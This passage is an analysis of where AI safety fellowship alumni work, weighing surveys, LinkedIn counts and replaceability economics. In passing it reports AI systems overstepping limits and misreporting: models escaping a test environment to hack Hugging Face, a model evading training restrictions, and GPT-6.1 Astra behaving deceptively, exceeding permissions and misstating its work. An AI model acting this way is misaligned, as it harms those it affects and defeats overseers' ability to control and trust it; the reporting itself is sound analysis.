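The survey's capabilities count could also be low by chance. If five of the 156 worked on capabilities and non-response was unrelated to careers, a random 72 would include at most one of the five nearly a quarter of the time. The survey is therefore good evidence that most respondents stayed in or near safety in 2024, but it doesn't establish whether the capabilities share was 2 or 6 percent.

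The share of alumni doing alignment work is just as sensitive to non-response. If only half of the non-respondents did alignment work, the share for all 156 alumni would be about 63 percent instead of 78.

### The eight-to-one ratio

In the 2026 discussion of Bergal's essay, one commenter used the survey to estimate that, leaving out independent researchers, about 35 MATS alumni had gone into safety for every one in capabilities. In the same discussion, the commenter who called MATS participants "our alumni" put the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs at 8 to 1, citing MATS career data that follow the same people over time.

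That comment included no counts, dates or definitions. The data may come from a project MATS described after the 2024 survey. MATS said it was separately researching where each of its alumni worked, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. Kidd said in 2026 that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis. Without that analysis, outsiders can only judge which explanations for the lower ratio are plausible.

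One possible explanation is that public records also cover people who don't answer surveys. For the 2024 group's ratio of safety to capabilities jobs to fall to 8 to 1, about 8 or 9 of the 84 non-respondents (about 10 percent) would have had to work on capabilities, assuming they held safety jobs as often as respondents did. If independent researchers also counted as safety workers, the number would be about 14, or 17 percent. Either is possible, but non-response would have to be strongly related to career choice.

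Small counts explain part of the gap without any such assumption. Adding the two late respondents changes the ratio from 35:1 to 35:3, or about 12:1.

Careers also change after a survey. The 21 independent researchers would all eventually need steadier work. If ten of them later took safety jobs and five took capabilities jobs, the ratio would fall from 35 to 1 to 45 to 6, or 7.5 to 1, even if nobody else changed jobs. If something like this happened, the early survey was accurate when MATS ran it but too optimistic as a forecast. The longitudinal data probably also include later cohorts, who entered a different job market and, by Kidd's account, had stronger engineering skills.

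The last explanation is that somebody reading public profiles classifies jobs differently from the people who hold them. The respondent who was joining Hubinger's safety team gave their future title as "Member of Technical Staff". Someone who found that title on LinkedIn, with Anthropic as the employer, would have to guess whether the job was in safety. Wrong guesses could make a count based on public profiles overstate or understate the number of people in capabilities.

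Kidd has given another estimate that is hard to reconcile with 8 to 1. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, he estimated that about 2 percent of alumni work on capabilities at frontier companies. If 80 percent of alumni work in safety, as MATS claims, a ratio of 8 to 1 implies that 10 percent work on capabilities. Both numbers can be right only if four out of five of those people work outside frontier companies, perhaps at start-ups or large technology companies that train smaller models. Otherwise, Kidd and the later commenter used different definitions or data. The 2 percent figure is more relevant for someone who worries mainly about the most powerful systems, but it is an estimate in a forum comment and Kidd didn't show how he reached it.

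### MATS's 80 percent claim

Several MATS recruitment notices give the 80 percent figure, but they don't all apply it to the same alumni. *Apply to MATS 9.0* limits it to those who finished before 2025, as does the version of the summer 2026 call that MATS sent to an academic mailing list. In the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, MATS wrote that about 80 percent of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, with no cut-off date. By then it had supported 446 fellows, many of whom had finished in 2025 or later and so were not covered by the narrower claim.

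Another MATS follow-up shows why the cut-off matters. Some fellows continue their projects in an extension after the main program, and MATS checked on 36 of them within five months of the end of a 2024 extension. By December 2024, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety, 22 percent were doing some safety-related work, and 17 percent had not found a job.

Most of the fellows working full-time on safety didn't have a job at a safety organization. Of all fellows, 6 percent, or two people, worked at technical safety organizations, 33 percent were doing independent research, and 22 percent were pursuing doctorates. Another 6 percent were building their skills in industry, outside AI safety. It is accurate to say that 61 percent were working on safety, but readers might wrongly take that to mean that 22 people had been hired.

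The same follow-up is relevant to the argument that fellowships supply the frontier companies. Most of the fellows hoped to join one, but MATS found no clear case of someone with that plan succeeding. Their hopes support Habryka's view of what participants want, but the lack of clear successes suggests that finishing a fellowship didn't quickly get them hired. Some may have succeeded later, since five months is a short time to find a job at a company with several interview rounds.

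Kidd estimated that by late 2025, 22 percent of all MATS alumni were doing safety work at for-profit companies, based on 80 percent of alumni working in safety and 27 percent of those being at for-profits. The category includes small companies that sell safety tools as well as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the share at frontier companies must be lower. Together with his estimate that 2 percent of alumni work on capabilities, this suggests that MATS alumni at AI companies are mostly in jobs they regard as safety work, though it is disputed whether those jobs make AI safer.

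MATS doesn't say in its notices what the other 20 percent do. Some may be doctoral students in unrelated subjects, some may work on capabilities, and MATS may have lost track of others.

### What other programs publish

Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, reviewed what 17 programs publish about their results. She is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs. She used AI to find and extract the claims, then checked each figure against the live page. The 17 included MATS, ARENA, SPAR, BlueDot Impact, LASR Labs, ERA (a Cambridge fellowship), Anthropic's fellowship and Astra, which the Berkeley research center Constellation runs.

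Only two of the 17 organizations, one of them MATS, published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Two published caveats beside their headline figure. None had decided how to measure success before a cohort started. She also found that some gave different figures in different places, such as a blog post and a job advertisement, which she attributed to evidence being updated over time.

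The table gives outcome figures for individual programs and one independent count across nine of them. The MATS entries come from MATS's own data or staff.

| Program | Date | People covered | Response rate or coverage | In safety | In capabilities | Other or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programs | 2024 | 72 | 46% | 78%, of whom more than a third were independent | 1.4% | About 21% |
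| MATS extension | December 2024 | 36 | Not given | 61% full-time, 22% partly | Not given | 17% without employment |
| MATS, alumni from before 2025 | 2025–26 | Not given | Not given | 80% | About 2% at frontier companies, by Kidd's estimate | About 18% |
| Nine fellowships, from LinkedIn | Probably 2025 | 647 | A third to a half of alumni | About 80% | About 4.5% in jobs outside safety teams at frontier companies | About 15% |
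| LASR Labs | Cited in 2026 | Not given | Not given | 90% | Not given | 10% |
| Talos Fellowship | Cited in 2026 | 83 | Not given | 70% (58 people) | Not given | 30% |
| BlueDot Impact | Cited in 2026 | Not given | Not given | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | Not given | 75% |

The figures in the last three rows are the weakest. Thomas-Walters found LASR's claim that 90 percent of alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security" only in recruitment posts. That wording would include someone who did a year of safety work and then joined a pretraining team. Talos, which trains people for AI governance, published its figure in an appeal for donations. BlueDot didn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it had counted.

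These percentages can't be used to rank the programs. BlueDot teaches large numbers of people who may be new to AI safety, while LASR takes small teams that already have technical skills, so a lower placement rate for BlueDot doesn't show that it teaches badly. A definition of "impactful" might also include jobs that critics would classify as capabilities work. None of the three figures gives the share of alumni working on capabilities, which is what critics most want to know.

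Thomas-Walters noticed that the programs with the most money tended to give the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full, including the least flattering estimate. Kidd replied that the camp had probably done so because its fundraising had largely failed, while better-funded programs had little reason to. He also pointed out that MATS, the best-funded of these programs, tries to share a lot of data. He said Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never made those investigations public. The largest funder may therefore know much more than anyone else about where alumni go, and critics can't check its conclusions.

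Publicity seems to have some effect on programs. Staff at ML4Good, which runs training camps and was not among the 17, said the audit prompted them to publish an assessment they had written for a funding application. In it, they reported a response rate and tried to estimate outcomes for people who didn't answer.

ERA's *Alumni outcomes* page profiles former fellows chosen by the program. One of them, Claire, moved to the Centre for the Governance of AI, where she led an international report on AI safety, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. Profiles like hers show which careers are possible, but not how common they are. Microsoft is also a major seller of AI products, so two people could classify her job differently.

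### An independent count from LinkedIn

Christopher Clay made the broadest attempt to count alumni without relying on the programs. For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, he collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had taken part in at least one of nine fellowships. They included 218 from MATS, 118 from the governance fellowship GovAI, 84 from ERA and 67 from the research fellowship Pivotal. He found that around 80 percent were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

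Clay's estimate is close to MATS's claim, but it is rougher than the agreement suggests. He extracted the data with AI tools and then judged himself whether each person worked in safety, without a formal definition. He asked readers to treat the results as directional rather than conclusive. His profiles also included people still in a fellowship, and if he counted them as working in safety, they raised the share even though their later careers were unknown.

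Clay could include only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and estimated that these were a third to a half of all alumni. A reader pointed out that he had found 218 MATS alumni, while MATS claimed 446. The missing people might have moved into work where nobody recognizes the name MATS, which the reader thought more likely, or they might be senior enough in AI safety to have removed it to stop strangers messaging them. If half of the missing people worked in safety and 80 percent of the others did, the true share of MATS alumni in safety would be about 65 percent.

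LinkedIn data probably has a different bias from an alumni survey. An engineer who left safety for a frontier company might ignore a survey from MATS but keep a selective fellowship on her profile because recruiters like it. People in government or independent research may have less reason to keep a profile up to date. A count that combined both sources would miss fewer people than either does alone.

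When a reader asked how many alumni worked at frontier companies, Clay estimated 4.5 percent, or around 30 people, excluding those explicitly on safety teams. This is more than double Kidd's 2 percent for MATS, but it covers nine programs, including some for policy staff, and includes any frontier-company job outside a safety team, such as lawyer or policy adviser at OpenAI. It also leaves out alumni who do capabilities work at smaller companies. With 80 percent of alumni in safety, there are about 18 in safety for each one in Clay's 4.5 percent.

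Some alumni in Clay's data were also still moving between programs. About 21.5 percent had done another fellowship besides the one he was studying, and 11 percent had done one afterwards. Among ERA alumni, 20 percent had gone on to another fellowship, almost twice the average. Clay thought this looked inefficient. One commenter, who had found that about 10 percent of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, compared it to students doing several internships before they graduate. Someone on a third short fellowship would be counted as working in safety, but hasn't yet shown that the field will employ them.

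Individual stories can reveal outcomes that counts and surveys miss. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* had helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety nonprofit, with recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's clearest effect on any participant was on someone who had been uninterested in AI safety but decided to work on it over the course of their conversations. A few months later, that person left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI, and has stayed there since. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. One case can't show how often this happened, but a survey on the last day of the workshop would have recorded it as a success.

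Kidd responded that OpenAI was not yet a pariah in AI safety when those workshops ran, and that some companies MATS alumni join now may become pariahs later. He is right that this makes outcome data hard to interpret. A program can update its count when opinions change if it records each graduate's employer, team and dates, rather than only "in safety".

### Alumni who start companies

Job counts reveal little about the companies that alumni start. According to *Apply to MATS 9.0*, 10 percent of alumni who finished before 2025 have co-founded active AI safety or security start-ups. Besides Apollo Research, MATS names Timaeus, Atla AI, Leap Labs, Theorem Labs and Workshop Labs. Respondents to the 2024 survey had also started Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval, and a fellow from the extension group had co-founded Decode Research.

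Kidd wrote that he had done little to encourage founders beyond giving a short talk in every program and inviting anyone interested to speak to him. He expects that most of the founders already wanted to start something.

The 10 percent covers only active companies that MATS regards as safety or security start-ups. It leaves out companies that closed, and it would leave out a graduate who founded a company to sell reinforcement-learning environments. The figure can show that MATS produces many safety founders, but it can't be compared with the number of founders who advance capabilities, because MATS doesn't report that number.

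Kidd counts two training-data start-ups (Mechanize and Calaveras) and about 150 safety organizations across the whole safety community, not just MATS, which is a ratio of about 75 to 1. If Habryka is right that many more such start-ups are coming, and 20 more appeared while the number of safety organizations stayed the same, the ratio would fall to about 7 to 1, close to the ratio for alumni jobs.

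People in the same discussion disagreed about whether some start-ups count as safety or capabilities work. One commenter thought that selling safety-related training environments was beneficial on balance, though people who know the field well would do more good in most technical safety work. The commenter reasoned that current models often lie about finishing tasks and write insecure code by accident, so engineers who catch a model doing this can't tell whether it is scheming. If better training removed the accidental failures, deliberate ones would stand out, and companies could make their monitoring much more sensitive.

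The commenter's main worry was that good training environments would make AI companies look more competent and less reckless than they are, and might prevent an early, visible failure that would have alarmed the public. They accepted this risk because they thought ordinary methods, done well, would more likely than not make AI systems safe enough to help align their successors. Someone who expects those methods to fail would see less benefit in better training and more harm in losing the warning.

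One person replied that the whole business was "pretty high-variance". They found environments that help monitor models interesting, but expected most companies to sell generic training data under a safety label. For example, a company might sell an environment in which a model practices navigating Wikipedia, and advertise it as reducing hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), when it would simply make the model more capable. On this view, nobody should count a start-up as promoting safety without first looking at what it sells and who buys it.

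In the same discussion, a commenter named Cleo argued that ordinary investors can back risky founders because they can't lose more than they put in, but that AI safety founders should be cautious because their start-ups can do as much harm as good. Kidd thought most such start-ups could do little harm, because so many people are already working to advance AI. He named a new frontier company and a toxic advocacy group as exceptions, and said Mechanize and Calaveras might be too.

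Founders are easier to track than employees, since companies name them publicly and usually describe their products. Anyone could list the companies that sell training environments and check which founders went through a safety program. Updating the list every year would test Habryka's prediction and cover founders who never answer an alumni survey.

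## Whether safety jobs at AI companies count as safety work

Estimates of capabilities spillover depend on whether a safety job at an AI company counts as safety work. Kidd estimates that 80 of every 100 MATS alumni work in safety, 22 of them at for-profit companies, and that another 2 do capabilities work at frontier companies.

| How to count the 22 company jobs | Safety | Capabilities | Ratio |
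|---|---|---|---|
| All as safety | 80 | 2 | 40 to 1 |
| As neither | 58 | 2 | 29 to 1 |
| Half as safety, half as capabilities | 69 | 13 | About 5 to 1 |
| All as capabilities | 58 | 24 | About 2.4 to 1 |

Even most critics would not go as far as the last row, because some of the 22 work at small companies that sell safety tools. But the ratio still differs eightfold between the first row and the third. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd accepted that someone might see the 22 percent as mostly "safetywashing", or making a company look safer than it is. He disagreed on balance but called it a valid concern.

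The choice can also determine whether a program is judged to do more good than harm. In the earlier example of 100 fellows, counting half of the safety jobs as capabilities work raised the break-even ratio from about 0.58 to about 2.2.

### What safety staff can do from inside

AI companies may never release their most dangerous models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to do better on a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one was a research prototype OpenAI never meant to release. A nonprofit that tests only released models could not have examined it beforehand.

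Safety staff can also write the rules that a company applies to itself. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which capabilities require stronger safeguards. He also oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. Defenders of such jobs expect a company to take warning signs more seriously if people who worry about catastrophe work alongside those who build the models.

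The third argument is that a safety method published by a nonprofit protects nobody until a developer uses it, whereas a company team can put the method into the next model. For example, OpenAI says it now monitors everything that GPT-6 Astra and similar models do inside the company, including their written reasoning, and requires them to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. Astral Codex Ten made a related argument about superintelligence: a company that takes safety seriously would probably try whatever half-finished alignment methods existed by then, even if that took some extra time and money.

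### What critics think the jobs achieve

Habryka doubts that this work has made much difference to the danger he cares about. He claimed that Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about as aligned as Anthropic's models and as likely to be safe if scaled up to superintelligence. Since Anthropic employs far more safety researchers than Moonshot, he thought the world's progress on safety would be about the same if those researchers had never worked there.

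He gave no measurements, and a reader asked whether he had evidence beyond an investigation in which Kimi K2 was less likely to encourage psychosis in users. Even if the two companies' models are equally safe, Moonshot may have copied methods that safety teams elsewhere had published. In that case, the similarity would be evidence that company safety work spreads.

Critics also think safety teams lend companies credibility. Ellen distinguishes how safe a system is from how safe outsiders think it is. He thinks nobody can make very general AI models safe at the rate companies are scaling them up. He concludes that the teams mostly improve the company's image, which makes the public less likely to demand restrictions.

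One person who debated this with Ellen pointed out that his view implies companies should spend less on safety, and wanted much stronger arguments before believing that. They also doubted that investors or regulators could tell a good safety team from a bad one, so talented people who refused to join would do little to damage the company's image. Ellen conceded that this was a fair argument. The critic added that staff who test for dangerous capabilities could make a company look less safe by finding some. Ellen answered that such a team is excellent marketing because it suggests the company's products are extraordinarily powerful.

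The disagreement is mainly about whether company methods can work for long enough. Ellen's opponent hoped the methods would keep models safe until AI systems could do much of the remaining safety research, but didn't expect the methods to control arbitrarily powerful AI. Someone who shares the opponent's hope should count many company jobs as safety work, while someone who shares Ellen's pessimism will think even sincere and competent work there is wasted or harmful.

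### Four kinds of job

The table lists safety jobs from the easiest to defend as safety work to the hardest.

| Job | Why it could count as safety work | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Researchers might catch a model concealing its aims when its behavior looks normal | Engineers could use the same knowledge to build stronger models |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Results can lead to safeguards or warn the public | Results advertise the model's power, and the company may release it anyway |
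| Preference training | Honest models that respect limits are safer, and the method reaches every user | Companies need it to make a product that people will buy |
| Work spanning alignment and pretraining | Staff could remove dangerous material before a model learns from it | Better pretraining improves a model at almost everything |

GPT-6 Astra illustrates both sides of the argument about evaluation. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find new vulnerabilities and work out how to attack secure systems without step-by-step human help. The evaluators' work had practical consequences, because OpenAI strengthened its protections in response, but the company still released the model in September 2026.

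Preference training is harder to classify because the same training process can serve both safety and capabilities. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to slack off when a task got difficult. But OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk that the model would do things nobody had authorized. Since persistence makes a model more useful to customers and restraint makes it safer, an engineer who adjusts the balance is doing both kinds of work, whatever her job title.

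A commenter on Kidd's essay tentatively suggested that such training could help safety researchers more than capabilities researchers by stopping models from telling users what they want to hear. The commenter thought this tendency in current models does little damage to capabilities research but might make a model useless for alignment research, where questions are vaguer.

The fourth kind of job is the hardest to judge from outside. A MATS alumnus who described their work as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" might have been removing weapon-making instructions from the training data, or might equally have been working mostly on making the next model more capable.

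A useful test is whether a company would pay for the work if it had no fear of catastrophe. It would certainly pay for most preference training, since an AI model that ignores instructions is hard to sell. It would pay for some evaluation, to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment, and probably for much less interpretability. The test is imperfect because work with commercial value can still reduce risk, but it identifies the jobs for which a safety program most needs evidence that it added something.

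### Moves between safety and capabilities teams

Critics predict that people who start on a safety team will later move to capabilities, but there is little public evidence about how often this happens. Companies don't publish their employees' internal histories, and it is hard to tell from a title such as "Member of Technical Staff" whether someone works on safety or capabilities, as it was for MATS alumni. Joe Carlsmith, for example, has that title at Anthropic and has written at length about restraining AI development for the sake of safety.

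The MATS survey found two alumni doing pretraining work at Anthropic, but it didn't establish whether either had started on a safety team. Ellen reported third-hand that Google made DeepMind's safety researchers help prepare Gemini for release. These cases show that the boundary between safety and capabilities work is easy to cross, but not how often people cross it.

The best-known departure of 2026 was that of Jacob Coxon, who had not held a safety job. He resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Sharma and Monalisa write in an opinion column, *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, that he had spent three years on pretraining at the two companies. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people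 overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

One of Bergal's commenters hoped that people who had been through a safety program and then worked on capabilities would change course if they saw evidence of danger. Coxon did change course in this way, and his warning may have carried more weight because he had helped build the models. But nothing in these accounts connects him to a safety program.

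### The July open letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list of signers that day. It had 1,134 names or anonymous entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

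The list of signers is good evidence that worry about losing control of AI extends well beyond safety teams. At least five OpenAI signers listed jobs in pretraining, and one wrote that he felt quite afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. An Anthropic recruiter and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. With these signers, it is hard to describe the letter as safety staff putting pressure on management.

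Safety staff may still have helped bring it about. When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it cited its own June research on AI systems that help build their successors, so work inside the company had shaped its public position. The Hugging Face attack is another likely cause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Employees who had never spoken to a safety researcher could have signed because of the attack.

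Most employees didn't sign the open letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi passes on an estimate that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Anthropic's higher share could mean that its safety staff have influenced their colleagues, that it hires people who are already worried, or that employees feel safer signing something their chief executive has signed.

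The letter is also relevant to Habryka's claim that people at these companies feel pressure to understate the risks. The signers wrote that AI could help create a much better future, but that this was "not guaranteed". Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this soft-pedaling. He said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2 to 20 percent or more than 90 percent. thezvi agreed that the sentence was weak, but thought its mild wording had made so many signatures possible.

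Some signers were much blunter in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race", and a Google employee worried that his company was making catastrophe more likely. The pressure Habryka describes doesn't silence everyone, but 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, signed anonymously, even though the statement was cautious and several of the industry's leaders had signed it.

None of this shows what safety programs contributed. The signers include Neel Nanda, who turned away from finance partly because of a call with 80,000 Hours, and Evan Hubinger, who has mentored MATS fellows. Nanda might not have been at Google DeepMind without that call, but the letter would probably have had much the same effect without his name. Comparing the 867 named signers with lists of program alumni would show how many had done a fellowship, but not whether the fellowship made them worried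 or they applied because they already were.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Giving up a product costs a company more than endorsing a letter, so it is stronger evidence that safety staff have influence inside the company. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking first. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users about its work.

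If the reported reasons are the real ones, people who test models for alignment can stop a release at a frontier company. Critics who think safety teams are only for show have to explain why OpenAI gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra when it was weeks away. One explanation is that the model was also a poor product. It was meant for long tasks with little supervision, and a business wouldn't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. The tests might have stopped the release because OpenAI's safety and commercial interests happened to coincide.

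Outside pressure may have mattered as well. On 20 September a different OpenAI model had got around restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then suspended training and tool use for its most capable models. It had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training. Safety and security staff presumably worked on many of those improvements, but because the pauses followed accidents, they are weaker evidence that staff can persuade a company to act before something goes wrong.

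OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before shelving its successor. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes concerns that Astra is harder to monitor for misaligned behavior. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. Safety staff therefore seem able to block some releases but only attach conditions to others.

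Canceling a release also doesn't determine how the company uses the model internally. Jain said that OpenAI's bar is particularly high when it releases a model to users. Critics who fear that AI will speed up AI research worry at least as much about internal use, where the main formal check OpenAI describes is its alignment evaluation.

The episode provides even less evidence about training programs, because OpenAI has not said who designed the tests or how those people entered the field. Program alumni may have written the decisive test, or OpenAI's ordinary engineers may have noticed the problem while trying the model on office work.

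### Robinson's resignation and the October firings

Robinson had more formal influence than most safety staff, but he concluded that OpenAI's culture was broken. In his resignation essay, excerpted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there who had experience keeping airplanes or nuclear reactors safe. He told WBOI that releasing models and learning from experience had worked well for chatbots, but that systems able to act in the world need far more redundancy (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

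Joshua Achiam, a colleague at OpenAI, publicly agreed with the core of this criticism. He added that Robinson had not joined with fixed opinions about existential risk and, to his knowledge, wasn't an effective altruist. Robinson's case suggests that people can do important safety work at a company, and then warn the public about the company, without entering the field through its usual channels.

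Also in October, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but gave no details. He believes he was actually fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organizations.

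OpenAI disputes this. In a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces, it attributes the firings to violations of its policies on handling sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and was still finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors. It published no evidence about the alleged violations, so outsiders can't judge which account is right.

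Korbak's job nearly passes Habryka's own test for a good position, because it involved helping outside investigators understand what OpenAI's agents had done. METR could report the scale of the attack partly because someone inside OpenAI had the job of answering its questions. But OpenAI could end that job at any time. Even if the firings were justified, other employees may now tell outsiders less, because the fired researchers say nobody told them specifically what they had done wrong.

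## Whether companies would have hired someone else anyway

Some readers told Ellen that the companies would simply hire someone else. The same argument could excuse a training program whose alumni go into capabilities work. It depends on replaceability, the extent to which an employer would have filled the same job with a similar person anyway. If replaceability is high, a fellowship that sends ten people to frontier companies barely changes what those companies can do. The same may be true of a fellowship that sends ten people to safety nonprofits.

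### One vacancy

80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) illustrates the idea with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the hospital would otherwise have hired someone who saved 95 of the same patients, her real contribution is five lives rather than 100.

An AI company might likewise have one opening on its pretraining team and choose a MATS alumnus over a runner-up who would have done 90 percent as much work. Hiring the alumnus then adds only a tenth of a researcher's work to the team.

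The real effect can be larger for two reasons. First, the company might not have found anyone else suitable at the salary it was offering, so by hiring the alumnus it has one more researcher than it would have had. Second, the runner-up may join a rival company, which then turns down someone else, who applies to a third. This continues until an employer creates an extra job or someone gives up and leaves for other work. How often each happens depends on the whole market.

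### A market with many jobs

Elasticities measure how strongly employers and workers respond to changes in pay. The elasticity of labor demand, e_d, is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when pay falls by 1 percent. The elasticity of labor supply, e_s, is the percentage of workers who leave for other work when pay falls by 1 percent.

Say one person joins a market of N equally skilled workers, and pay drops by a tiny fraction p as a result. Employers respond by creating N × e_d × p extra jobs, and N × e_s × p existing workers leave. Together these must make room for exactly one newcomer:

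N × e_d × p + N × e_s × p = 1

Only the first term is an increase in employment. Its share of the total is

e_d / (e_d + e_s)

In a market of 10,000 workers with a demand elasticity (e_d) of 1 and a supply elasticity (e_s) of 3, one newcomer lowers pay by 0.0025 percent. The equivalent of 0.75 existing workers leave, so employment rises by 0.25. With e_d = 2 and e_s = 0.5, pay falls by 0.004 percent and employment rises by 0.8. A newcomer adds more to employment when lower pay leads employers to hire more and few existing workers to leave.

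The fractions are averages. No company really changes its salaries because one more graduate applied. But if 1,000 newcomers lead employers to create 800 jobs, each newcomer creates 0.8 of a job on average, even though most of them change nobody's plans.

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* applies this model to several careers. In the model, one more recruit always adds between zero and one jobs. The number is close to zero where places are capped, as in British medical schools. It is probably under a half in banking and consulting, where workers can easily move to other industries, and over a half in charities, where workers often care about the cause and stay when pay falls. The model breaks down for a few very specialized jobs because employers can't find enough suitable people, and one more recruit then adds close to one job.

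The answer also depends on whether the market is defined as one company or all the frontier companies. A single company can usually attract more staff by paying slightly more than its rivals, so the supply of workers to that company is very elastic and one more applicant barely changes its size. For someone worried about AI development in general, the relevant market is all the frontier companies together, because they can't all grow by hiring from one another.

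### How career advisers changed their minds

Early effective altruists sometimes defended working in harmful industries by arguing that someone else would take the job anyway. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, objected that some firms don't hire to fill a fixed number of posts. He said the trading firm Jane Street hired everyone who was good enough and expanded as fast as it could find them, so hiring one trader didn't displace another. He called this threshold hiring. He also thought that hiring was too opaque for anyone to work out reliably who would have got a job instead.

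Paul Christiano, who later became known for his alignment research, was skeptical about threshold hiring. He asked how the firm had set its threshold. He argued that if more good people enter finance, the work gets more crowded, each trader earns the firm less, and the firm should slowly raise its threshold. The threshold would look fixed to someone inside the firm, but over several years the market would behave much as the supply-and-demand model predicts. He agreed with Kuhn that people often misused replaceability.

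Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8 jobs for each person who enters. He told Kuhn that 80,000 Hours had never claimed a replaceable worker does no harm. In 2015, however, the organization admitted that early on it had sometimes suggested a worker's direct effect was typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defense of potentially harmful jobs. It apologized, partly because the idea might also have discouraged people from working at organizations that do a lot of good. Its revised view was that replaceability does reduce a worker's effect, but by an uncertain amount, and that half of a large harm is still a large harm. It also objected on moral grounds that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first.

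In its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated August 2024), 80,000 Hours didn't find the argument that someone else would take the job very strong. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggested that the companies were short of talent.

One contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of 11 experts' views on capabilities jobs, was less worried, expecting the incentives for capabilities work to far exceed any boost from the people 80,000 Hours advises. Those people's contribution could be small compared with the whole industry's even if each of them were irreplaceable, so this is a reason to expect little spillover in total but not to discount each person's share. Another contributor noted that some capabilities work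 has less effect because other people are doing something very similar anyway. In that case, even an employee the company would not otherwise have hired can add little.

### Pay, poaching and headcount in 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence suggests that experienced frontier researchers are in a market closer to 0.8 than to 0.25. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, according to Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*, a Romanian report on a Wall Street Journal investigation. In TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars*, a recruiting specialist says that pay in AI and machine learning has risen 35 to 45 percent in two years, and a technology executive says that jobs that once took two or three months to fill now take four to six or more.

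The scarcity is greatest among people who have run large training projects. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* cites a headhunter's estimate that only about 200 people in China could lead one. Few companies have enough computing power to give people this experience, so higher pay can't quickly produce more of them, and e_s is low in the short run.

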